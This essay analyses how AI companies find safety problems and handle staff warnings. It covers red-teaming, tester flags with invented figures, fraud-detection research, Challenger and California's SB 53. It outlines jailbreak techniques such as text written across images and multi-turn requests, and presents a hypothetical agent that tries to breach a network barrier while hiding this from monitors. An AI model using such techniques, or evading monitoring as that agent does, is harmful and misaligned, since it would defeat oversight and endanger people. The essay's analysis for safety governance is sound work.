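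The format of a test can matter more than the number of trials. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, so a model that picks the safe option in a multiple-choice test may do worse when it writes freely or works as an agent. A difference that large makes a limit of 0.3% look much too precise.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a larger review of the research, similarly finds that benchmark results (scores on standard sets of test questions) do not reliably predict how models behave in real use. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. It also concludes that people use these systems in too many ways for testers to anticipate every failure before release.

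### What people bring to testing

A person testing a model can try a different approach after an odd answer, which a fixed set of test questions doesn't allow. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team does this. In one operation, the team tried to get illegal content out of a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests, but it often complied when the testers wrote the same kind of instruction across a picture. It would have scored well on a test made up only of typed requests.

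Red-teamers can also look for harms that nobody has defined yet. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks "measure preexisting notions of harm", so the benchmarks are little help when a model gains a new ability. To test whether a persuasive model could run scams, the team gave a model instructions on persuasion tactics and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced an automated system that could talk a victim through a scam.

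Some faults lie outside the model, so testing only the model's answers would miss them. For example, the same team found that a video-processing product used an outdated component, which let an attacker upload a malicious file and possibly reach internal systems.

Some answers also need human judgment. Microsoft uses AI models to grade simple cases, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but finds them less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. To judge emotional harm, its red-teamers ask themselves whether a reply makes them uncomfortable. They have played bereaved or suicidal users in long conversations, and are working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for judging the replies. OpenAI's expert testers relied on a similar feeling in April 2025, but had no guidelines that might have helped them explain it.

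Employees also know how a result was produced. A company might report a safety score of 98% because 10 of 500 test conversations went badly. The engineer who ran the test may know that another 40 conversations, the longest ones, crashed the grading software and that the team left them out to meet a deadline. If half of those also went badly, the model failed in 30 of 540 conversations, and its score should be 94.4%. An executive who sees only the summary has no reason to ask about the 40 omitted conversations.

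Staff with access to training records and logs can notice problems even earlier. They may see a model's answers change after a new reward signal, or find that it passed a task by cheating. At OpenAI, people who read the records of GPT-4o's trials found that some apparent successes were not real successes. Few people can see all of this, however. A red-teamer may never look at the training data, and an engineer who knows the training well may rarely talk to the finished model.

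The Microsoft paper is good evidence that skilled people find things that benchmarks miss. It is weaker evidence of how often they do, because the team was describing its own work and chose the examples. The paper also acknowledges that a red-teamer who gets one harmful reply cannot tell from it how often the model would give that reply, why it did so, or which other requests would have the same effect. People may disagree about whether the reply is harmful at all.

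Staff can test a suspicion that might seem a matter of taste by running the same prompt many times. When Microsoft's team suspected an image generator of gender bias, it wrote prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their sex. It ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand, which produced a percentage that other people could check.

### Human and automated red teaming

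Software can do much of this repetitive work and can also look for weaknesses by itself. Microsoft built a tool called PyRIT partly because it had too many products to test entirely by hand. PyRIT writes variations on a prompt, runs known attacks and grades the replies.

Software often does better than people in direct comparisons. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared the two on a set of hacking challenges and found that automated attempts succeeded more often on most of them. Software did best where the solution required a systematic search, while people sometimes did better where it required a new idea.

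People and software also find different weaknesses. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), human testers often miss unnatural inputs that programs discover by using a model's internal workings. Automated systems do not readily find some tricks that people have found, such as spreading a request over several messages, putting it in the past tense or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. These tricks tend to work on many models. The paper also reports that the best AI attackers perform about as well as experienced human red-teamers.

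The inputs that people miss may matter less than they seem to. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that real attackers mostly use simple methods, and that hand-written tricks spread much more widely on internet forums than computer-generated strings. However, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes human testing as hard to reproduce and limited to a small part of the possible inputs. The automated system in that paper kept finding new weaknesses after other methods had stopped. But it detected failures with 89% accuracy, so it misjudged about one case in nine, and somebody would still have to check the important cases.

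These comparisons need some caution. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that human testers vary widely in skill and that a program can make far more attempts for the same money. AI models have also improved considerably since 2025, so automated attackers have probably improved relative to human testers.

A more basic limit is that the comparisons measure how often an attacker achieves a given goal, not who would notice a harm that nobody had listed. Staff seem most useful for noticing such harms. A company could have an AI model review conversations and flag anything strange, which would probably catch some oddities. But if the reviewing model had learned from much the same data and ratings as the model under review, it might share that model's faults and fail to flag them.

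### What a flag is worth after the tests pass

A tester's objection matters most when the evaluations look good, since a failed evaluation may stop the launch anyway. How seriously an executive should take the objection depends on how often bad launches occur and how often testers object to good ones. AI companies do not seem to have published either number, so the figures here are invented.

Suppose 5% of a company's planned launches are bad. Bad launches pass the tests 60% of the time, and good ones 95%. Expert testers flag 50% of the bad launches and 10% of the good ones. Within each group, they flag launches that pass the tests as often as those that fail.

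Out of 20,000 planned launches, 1,000 would be bad and 19,000 good. (No company has that many, but the large total avoids fractions.) The tests would pass 600 of the bad ones and 18,050 of the good ones, which the testers would then divide as follows:

| Launches that pass the tests | Bad | Good | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 18,050 | 3.2% |
| With a flag | 300 | 1,805 | 14% |
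| Without a flag | 300 | 16,245 | 1.8% |

A pass alone reduces the chance of a bad launch from 5% to 3.2%. If the testers then raise a flag, the chance rises to 14%, well above the original 5%. In this example, the testers' doubts outweigh the good test results.

The flag is worth acting on even though the launch is probably fine. If a short delay would reveal any serious fault, it is justified whenever a bad launch would do more than about seven times as much harm as the delay. Without a flag, the bad launch would have to do about 55 times as much harm. Even a weak warning can justify delaying a chatbot's new personality by a week, because the delay does little harm, but it may not justify delaying a product that thousands of hospitals are waiting for.

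But six flags in seven are false. If testers flag five launches that passed the tests, there is a 46% chance that all five flags are false (0.857⁵). Five false alarms in a row are therefore normal even for testers whose flags multiply the odds of a bad launch by five, but a manager who sees them could easily conclude, wrongly, that the testers always complain and nothing ever happens.

An independent second opinion helps a great deal. If another tester with the same record independently flags the launch, the chance that the launch is bad rises to about 45%. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if the second tester has already heard the first one's concerns, so companies should ask testers to write down their views before discussing them.

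### When testers and tests share a blind spot

The example assumed that testers are as likely to spot a bad launch that passed the tests as one that failed them. They may be less likely to spot one that passed, because they often work closely with the test designers and may overlook the same things.

Testers with the same overall record would be less useful if they mostly flagged launches that the tests already catch. They might still flag 500 of the 1,000 bad launches, but these could include all 400 that the tests catch and only 100 of the 600 that pass. Among launches that pass, there would be 100 correct flags and the same 1,805 false ones. A flagged launch would then have a 5.2% chance of being bad, instead of 14%. An unflagged launch would have a 3% chance, hardly lower than the 3.2% that the company knew from the tests alone.

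The opposite can also happen. If the testers flag 450 of the bad launches that pass and only 50 of those that fail, a flagged launch has a 20% chance of being bad, and an unflagged one has a 0.9% chance. These testers are much more useful to the company, although they catch the same number of bad launches in total.

A company that wants useful warnings should therefore choose some testers who think differently from the people who write its evaluations. A nurse, a teacher or someone who handles complaints may know less about AI but may notice things the specialists miss. The company also needs to keep looking for new problems after it turns a tester's complaint into a test. Once OpenAI had a test for flattery, for example, a tester who could only recognise flattery added less.

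### Who finds corporate fraud

Without figures from AI companies, the nearest evidence comes from research on who uncovers corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. No single kind of person or institution uncovered more than 20% of them.

Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, 7%. The media and regulators outside finance exposed 13% each. Dyck and colleagues attribute the employees' share partly to what people learn through their ordinary work. An accountant who processes false invoices may discover a fraud without extra effort, while an outside investigator has to search for it.

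Inside knowledge mattered less in the biggest cases. It increased the chance of detecting a fraud by 15 percentage points overall, but the effect disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements. With that weighting, the media's share rose to 24%. A journalist has good reason to spend months on a huge fraud and may find enough public information to expose it, but that would be harder with an unreleased AI model.

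A more recent count gives employees a larger share. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases worldwide in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employers' expense. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and 55% of those tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered about 24% of all cases. Internal audits found 15%, and management reviews found 13%.

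Some formal checks found fraud sooner than tips did. According to ACFE, frauds uncovered by a tip had typically lasted 12 months, compared with 7 months for those found by automated monitoring of transactions or data, 12 for internal audits and 18 for external audits. Formal checks can also improve. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors' share of discoveries rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when new standards gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. AI evaluations may likewise catch more risks after a public failure.

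Both studies give some support for listening to employees as well as relying on formal checks. But the comparison with AI is loose. At least one person involved in a fraud knows about it, and colleagues may see the false invoice or the unexplained money. An AI model may have a dangerous fault that nobody knows about. Investigators can also usually establish whether money is missing, while experts may argue for years about whether a model is dangerous.

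It is also unclear which group AI safety staff resemble. They are employees, but the company pays them to look for problems, as it does its internal auditors. A red-teamer who finds a fault during a planned exercise is more like an auditor than an accountant who discovers fraud by chance. The shares are also not adjusted for the size of each group. A large company has thousands of employees and perhaps a few dozen auditors, so 17% against 10% does not mean that the average employee is better at finding fraud than the average auditor.

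These studies start with frauds that somebody found and do not count employees' mistaken accusations, so they cannot show how often employees' suspicions are right. The ACFE report covers only cases that ACFE members investigated. Dyck and colleagues started with 2,171 lawsuits and removed weak ones, including those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. That made sense for a study of who exposes fraud, but it also removed many of the likely false alarms.

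The employees' share also depends partly on whether they are willing to speak. In American healthcare, where someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare workers are unlikely to be three times as observant as other workers, so the reward probably explains much of the difference. Similarly, if a company's safety staff raise few alarms, they may be seeing problems and not reporting them.

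### Why the public record is biased

The cases at AI companies have the same problem. People remember warnings that came true, especially when the company ignored them. If a tester objects to a launch that then goes well, neither the tester nor the company has a reason to publicize the objection.

The invented launches show how much this can distort the record. Among the launches that passed the tests, testers raised 300 correct flags and 1,805 false ones. If the public eventually heard about 30% of the correct flags but only 1% of the false ones, it would know of 90 correct flags and 18 false ones. Testers would seem to be right 83% of the time, when the true figure was 14%. False alarms generally become famous only if they are as strange as the claim that LaMDA was sentient.

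Some correct warnings are also missing from the public record. If a tester raises a concern and engineers fix the fault before launch, there is no scandal and probably no article. The best-run companies might have many such cases. Their absence biases the record in the other direction, because it hides times when staff were right and their managers listened. Nobody outside the companies knows how many warnings of either kind are missing, so the well-known cases cannot be used to calculate how often staff are right.

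Hindsight adds to the problem, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Investigators also start from a disaster and search backwards for warnings. If 500 employees each post one worry a month on an internal message board, they will post 6,000 in a year, and somebody will probably have warned of something similar to whatever goes wrong. Investigators rarely look at the other 5,999 worries, which they would need to do to judge that warning fairly.

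The press may also credit the wrong person. Dyck and colleagues concluded that the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal first exposed the fraud at Enron, although Sherron Watkins, an employee, became known as the company's whistleblower. She contributed important details when the scandal was already emerging. An employee who defies powerful managers makes a better story than a chain of discoveries, so popular accounts may exaggerate how much one person saw.

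Safety staff may also have been more worried than other people before taking the job. Someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic has a strong reason to choose this work, and may be quicker to see danger in an ambiguous result. Suppose the testers in the earlier example were anxious, and flagged 80% of bad launches and 40% of good ones. If they flagged a launch that had passed its evaluation, the chance that it was bad would be only 6.2%. Their silence would be more reassuring than that of the calmer testers, because the chance of a bad launch when they raised no flag would be 1.1% rather than 1.8%.

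A worried person's alarm can still be correct. Product teams are biased too, because people who choose to build and sell AI products probably worry less than average, and many of them own shares that gain value from a successful launch. An executive who discounts the testers' fears as biased should also discount the product team's confidence.

Companies could find out how reliable their testers are. Before each launch, testers would record any concerns, how likely they thought a serious fault was, and when they expected it to show up. Someone outside the product team would later check every entry, including those about launches that went well. If a concern led engineers to find and fix a fault, it would count as correct even though the fault harmed no users.

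Measuring how often staff are right would take time. If seven of the first 50 flags proved correct, the measured rate would be 14%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 26%. Even a rough figure would help an executive decide whether to delay a launch because a tester has a bad feeling about it.

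## Why concerns are voiced, softened or ignored inside companies

A record of testers' concerns is useful only if the testers write down what they really think. An employee who notices something wrong must decide whether to mention it, a manager whether to pass it on and in what words, and an executive whether it justifies a delay. Each of them has reasons, some of them good, to let the matter drop.

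### What an employee risks

A tester who holds up a launch may lose a promotion, the goodwill of colleagues or, since the industry is small, the next job. Many employees also own shares in their company. In its old exit agreements, OpenAI threatened to take equity away from critics, but owning shares can discourage criticism even without a threat. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites evidence that groups may behave dishonestly when their members share a reward, and suggests that a launch or a rise in the company's value could be one. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so an alarm that delayed either sale could have cost an employee's colleagues money too.

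*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. As reasons, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity. The survey, by the firm Movchan Agency, is weak evidence about safety staff. Its question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales demonstration counts the same as someone who kept quiet about a dangerous model. "AI workers" could also include many people who have never tested a leading company's model.

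AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who speak up, has designed a more relevant survey with Coventry University. It asks staff at six leading AI companies what stops them from raising concerns. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but makes it harder to confirm that they work at one of the six companies.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and four of the 25 refused to be recorded. One interviewee, called Dave in the study, had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected to be the person who found a problem just before a launch, and he would have had no protection if he reported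 it. The sample was small and partly recruited through referrals, so it cannot show how common his experience is. The study also dealt more with fairness than with catastrophic risks.

Some employees keep quiet because they doubt their own judgement. A tester may have seen only one odd conversation with a model that hundreds of capable people built and that passed every test. If colleagues noticed the same thing and said nothing, each may take the others' silence as a sign that all is well. If five testers notice a fault and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one speaks is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If they all follow the mood of the team, it could be as low as 30%.

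Others stay quiet because they expect nothing to come of speaking up. In a 2000 paper, the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described organisational silence, in which employees widely withhold from their superiors what they know about problems. They trace it to managers who dislike bad news, assume that employees are self-interested and believe that management knows best. Such managers centralise decisions and create few ways for criticism to reach them. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous, and new staff learn this from their colleagues. The paper offers a theory and does not measure how common such silence is. But if the theory is right, a manager who dismisses one employee's concern may also silence everyone who hears about it. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring say that no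 new security measures followed, which probably did not encourage others to raise concerns.

The leading AI companies fit this theory only partly. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) describes a government-commissioned report that found serious concern among their staff. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying" (Isaac and Conger, *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*). The message suggests that staff had talked freely among themselves. But six of the people Isaac and Conger interviewed said that some workers were now asking top executives for a pause, and executives had given similar warnings in public. Staff and executives at these companies do speak up about the general danger of AI, but employees may find it harder to object to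 a particular launch on a particular date.

### Leaving or staying to argue

The economist Albert Hirschman described a related choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them more willing to stay and argue. Their arguments carry more weight if they could plausibly leave, but those who care most about the problem are often the first to go, leaving nobody to press the point.

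Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, including some who stayed and some who left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. According to SMARTmania's Czech article about the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found people through its own contacts, safety staff were over-represented, and 12 of the 22 recorded interviews had been published. The interviews explain why some people stay or leave, but they can't be used to judge what most employees think.

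The possibility that more staff would leave may already have influenced OpenAI. In August 2026 it paused some work on its models after several senior safety staff left. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. He was judging from outside the company, but researchers who can easily find another job have some power over an employer that needs them.

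When someone resigns quietly, managers can tell that the person is unhappy but not why. Coxon explained his reasons for leaving to millions of people, but Anthropic lost a critic who could have seen its next model. The anonymous employees who talked to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* could keep their jobs and still make their concerns public, but their executives could not ask them which model or test they meant.

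AIWI looked at six AI whistleblowers whose names are public. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and in every case the company made some change. This is some evidence against the belief that speaking up is useless, although people whose warnings changed nothing are less likely to become well known. It offers little reassurance to employees who want to raise concerns only internally, since all six eventually went outside.

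### How a warning weakens on its way up

Employees often soften a concern before they raise it. Kate, another of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, said she very rarely used words like "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and offered instead to help them make a better product. This was sensible, because it won cooperation from people who might have become defensive. But a manager may feel freer to ignore a suggested product improvement than a warning of harm.

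Managers then summarise what they hear. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a serious fault at 30%, and three managers in turn each cut the figure they receive by a third to allow for the engineer's anxiety. The executive hears of a 9% chance (0.3 × (2/3)³), though no manager has lied and each may think their adjustment was modest.

The best-documented example from outside AI is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. The day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had worried that the seals might not work in the cold. The forecast was about 26°F (−3°C), far below the 53°F (12°C) they considered the lowest safe temperature.

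Two NASA managers gave the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident different accounts of their first call with Thiokol the evening before the launch. Judson Lovingood understood that the company was recommending a delay. Stanley Reinartz heard only "some questions and issues" that needed looking into. He told the director of his NASA centre about the concerns that evening, but decided not to tell the manager of the shuttle programme. Thiokol's engineers continued to object after their management changed its mind and supported the launch. The people who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation or the continuing objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

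### Normalisation of deviance and structural secrecy

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan compares Challenger with the shuttle Columbia, which NASA lost in 2003 after a piece of foam struck it. Vaughan, who worked for the board that investigated Columbia, argues that in both cases NASA's engineers had seen the fault for years and had gradually come to accept it. She does not think that poor communication by a few managers explains the Challenger accident.

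She calls this the normalisation of deviance. People see a system depart from its expected performance, judge the risk acceptable and carry on. When nothing terrible happens, they treat the departure as normal, and a somewhat larger one then looks acceptable too. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, but the next flight often had little or no damage, so engineers thought they had understood or fixed the problem. Later the erosion became so frequent that they took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted, and flying with it looked reckless only to outsiders after the accident.

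The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger was lost, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38% (0.96²⁴).

Vaughan's second idea, structural secrecy, is that an organisation's structure and people's dependence on one another for information can hide how serious a problem is from those responsible for oversight, even when nobody conceals anything. NASA reviewed each flight at four levels, but the upper levels relied on analysis from the project groups whose work they were reviewing. An assessment that reached the top looked well supported because several panels had approved it, even though all the approvals rested on the same analysis.

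The Challenger commission found that a project manager had waived a launch restriction caused by the O-rings for six flights in a row, and that the most senior managers knew of neither the restriction nor the waivers. Vaughan therefore overstates her case when she claims that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem and its history, and that the question was how dangerous they thought it was. But the senior managers' ignorance fits her idea of structural secrecy well. She is also persuasive that replacing managers is not enough. The managers responsible for the Challenger decision were transferred or retired early, and NASA still lost Columbia in much the same way 17 years later.

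Both processes could occur at an AI company. Staff may get used to minor breaches by agents, and when OpenAI's agents took over internal software in July 2026, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board that other staff had already found. However, AI companies replace their models every few months. This gives staff less time to get used to a particular fault, but it also makes a record of harmless faults in one model a poor guide to the next.

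### The manager's choice

A manager who receives a concern has to weigh a missed launch date against the risk of harm. Everyone will notice the delay, while the harm might never happen and would fall mostly on people outside the company.

Suppose a one-week delay would cost the company $5 million. Testers think there is a 10% chance that the model has a fault that would do $200 million of harm, and that a week would be enough to find it. The expected harm is $20 million, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the delay would save it an expected $2 million, and a manager who considers only the company's finances would launch. Waiting would make financial sense only if the company bore at least a quarter of the harm.

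The manager's own position may also affect whether a concern is acted on. Morgan, a former engineer who worked on ethics at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a product launch. The interviewees also said that product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when any serious change meant missing the launch date. Reviews early in the design went much better because the team could still change direction easily.

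An employee may spend half a year convincing a manager that a fault matters, then lose that manager in a reorganisation and have to start again with someone who has never heard of it. One intern in the study had three bosses in three months.

### Who has to prove their case

Thiokol later explained that its managers judged the boosters safe after its engineers could not prove that flying below 53°F was unsafe. The engineers could not have proved it, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. They had good grounds for doubt, but they needed something closer to certainty to stop the launch.

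Ali and colleagues found a similar demand at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. James, the intern with three bosses, worked on slowing down harmful activity on its platform. His team had to show that the company would lose less money by slowing this activity down than by leaving it alone. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and the company's data systems made it hard to collect.

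If product teams had to prove a model safe before launch, the company would never release anything, because no number of tests can prove that. A reasonable compromise is to have the employee give specific grounds for concern, without having to prove that the model is dangerous. The product team would then have to answer those grounds in writing before the launch, and couldn't just point to good scores on other tests.

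Who pays the safety team also matters. According to Vaughan, NASA's internal safety organisation depended on the agency for its money and authority, lost staff to cost-cutting and could not run its own tests to challenge the engineers' assessments. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that no one invited a safety representative to the call between NASA and Thiokol the night before the launch.

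The commission recommended a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety teams at its centres still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. An outside panel was independent but inspected too rarely to know what was going on. AI companies also face a trade-off between independence and close knowledge of the work. A safety team that works alongside the engineers but has independent funding would have some of both.

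### Which tests the company builds

Incentives can affect which risks a company finds, even before any employee has a concern to raise. Someone decides which risks get staff, data and computing time, which tests will be ready for the launch, and which test results can stop it. If the people making these decisions are responsible for launch dates, the company may overlook a risk even if its testers are honest and its executives listen.

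Suppose a product manager can pay for one of two tests. The first takes two days and finds a serious problem in one launch out of 100. The second takes three weeks and finds one in one launch out of ten. A manager whose bonus depends on launching on time will prefer the first. The company can then truthfully report that its models pass 99% of the time, and the safety staff won't have the results they would need to object.

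Product managers have little reason to oppose a test that only tracks progress, but a test that can block a launch gives the people who run it some power over the launch date. In spring 2025, OpenAI routinely tested what users liked but had no finished test for sycophancy. Nothing suggests that anyone kept one out on purpose. A company needs to know what its customers like, so it will naturally build those tests early and maintain them well.

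Companies also respond more readily to risks that are easy to count. Several employees interviewed by Ali and colleagues were trying to define measures of fairness because their companies rewarded work through metrics. When they recommended a tool for checking how a product treated different groups, engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%. There was often no good answer, and looking for one took time away from fixing a product that staff already knew was unfair.

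Incentives do not decide everything, however. AI companies spend a lot on tests for biological weapons and hacking. These tests attract few customers and can delay a profitable model, as they did with Astra. Some cheap tests are also better than expensive ones. To limit the influence of launch dates, a company could give its safety staff a budget for tests they choose, and let people outside the product group decide which tests can block a launch. It could also publish a list of the tests it considered but did not build, and explain why.

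### The employers' side

Executives hear too many concerns to stop work for each one, and some concerns conflict. One employee may warn that a chatbot says too much to suicidal users, while another warns that it refuses to talk to them and leaves them without support. The executive has to choose, and the employee who is overruled may feel ignored.

Delaying a release can do harm as well as cost money, because the new model may be safer than the one it replaces. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so postponing it for more tests would have left people using GPT-4o for longer.

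Safety staff may lack relevant information. For example, a red-teamer who gets a dangerous answer out of a model may not know that a filter in the finished product would block it. Safety staff also don't usually answer for the consequences of a delay, so they may be too quick to ask for one. A product manager who wouldn't suffer the harm that a delay could prevent may likewise refuse it too readily.

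Siva, a director at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that small teams could not audit all of its products, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He was right about the small teams. But he also said that fairness problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly and publicly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms. Some other companies had begun to require an assessment of every product's likely effects at the start of development, with a committee to review the sensitive products. Staff mostly liked this approach, which leaves specialists more time for the products that need it.

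Companies have sometimes chosen caution. Google kept its chatbot Meena from the public in 2020, and OpenAI delayed Astra and dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. An employee who had worried about one of these models might never learn whether the worry influenced the decision, and could still believe that nobody listened.

### Whether competition is to blame

Many critics blame competition. Coxon said that OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause at dangerous levels of capability, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about AI, but Anthropic itself gave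 competition as a reason for changing its policy.

Competition does not decide everything, though. OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 despite a strong reason to keep going. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and both companies were preparing to sell shares. Because the pause was only partial and OpenAI could keep selling its existing models, it hurt the company less than it might have.

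OpenAI held back both Astra models after tests found a specific danger, but went ahead with a launch despite its testers' unease in April 2025. Similarly, Vaughan notes that NASA always halted flights for a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not take the time to fully study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Competition probably matters most for ambiguous warnings, because a company that would stop for a proven danger may be unwilling to lose a week finding out whether a suspected one is real.

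NASA's example also shows that a company can ignore a warning even when it has no close competitor. No one else was about to launch a shuttle in January 1986, but NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule, partly because it needed Congress to renew its funding every year. Meta's leaders did little about the survey figures Arturo Béjar sent them, even though no launch was at stake.

Some executives say they would slow down if others did too. Sam Altman told employees in September 2026 that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The companies also feared that an agreement to pause might break competition law. This is a real obstacle, but Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks that companies exaggerate the need for coordination and could stop on their own, SMARTmania reports.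 A joint slowdown would make it easier for a manager to agree to a delay. It would be much less help to an employee who is afraid to ask for one, or to a safety team with no money to run its own tests.

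## Reporting channels and legal protection

An employee who cannot persuade her manager to delay a launch can take the concern to someone else inside or outside the company. Her legal protection depends on where she works and what kind of harm she fears.

Suppose a red-teamer named Ruth works at a large AI developer in San Francisco. The company's new agent has passed every required test, and the company has broken no law. But in three weeks of testing, Ruth has twice seen the agent try to get past a network barrier and hide the attempt from the company's monitors. She thinks the agent could one day shut down a group of hospitals without anyone telling it to.

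### Channels inside the company

Ruth would normally start with her manager. At OpenAI, a concern about severe risks can then go to the Safety Advisory Group. The escalation rules that followed the Hugging Face attack are meant to make staff report behaviour like this. If her manager did not act on the concern, she could use the anonymous hotline. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, describes the hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to regulators.

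In the 2024 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about that officer. This channel would not quite suit Ruth, because her company has followed its policy. She might do better with comments like those Anthropic's staff write on each draft risk report. Those comments go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a commenter can explain why the evidence of safety is weak without alleging a breach.

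The Future of Life Institute grades companies on governance and accountability. Three of the four measures in that category concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who speak up. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect its dismissal of three safety employees that autumn.

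Meta's low grade shows that a written policy may be worth little. The institute found the policy reasonable, but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. It also urged three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, to set up and publicise whistleblower policies.

### California's SB 53

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and its whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026. They cover "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from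 public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies probably qualify by now, since companies keep training bigger models.

**Who is covered.** The rule on reporting dangers that break no law protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. Ruth almost certainly qualifies, but it is less clear who else does. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. An engineer who tests a product on his own initiative, as Shane Jones did at Microsoft, would probably not qualify.

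The employee must be reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

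This rule covers Ruth's fear about the hospitals if she can reasonably argue that more than 50 patients could die or be seriously injured. It would not cover her fear if she expected a criminal to direct the attack, however many people it hurt. It would also not cover a worry that a chatbot was encouraging suicidal users, even if hundreds might die, because the deaths would happen separately and encouraging suicide is not clearly on the list. Concerns about the users harmed by GPT-4o would therefore have been hard to bring under this rule. So would the complaints two OpenAI employees made about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, unless they had reason to expect far more harm than the attack is known to have caused.

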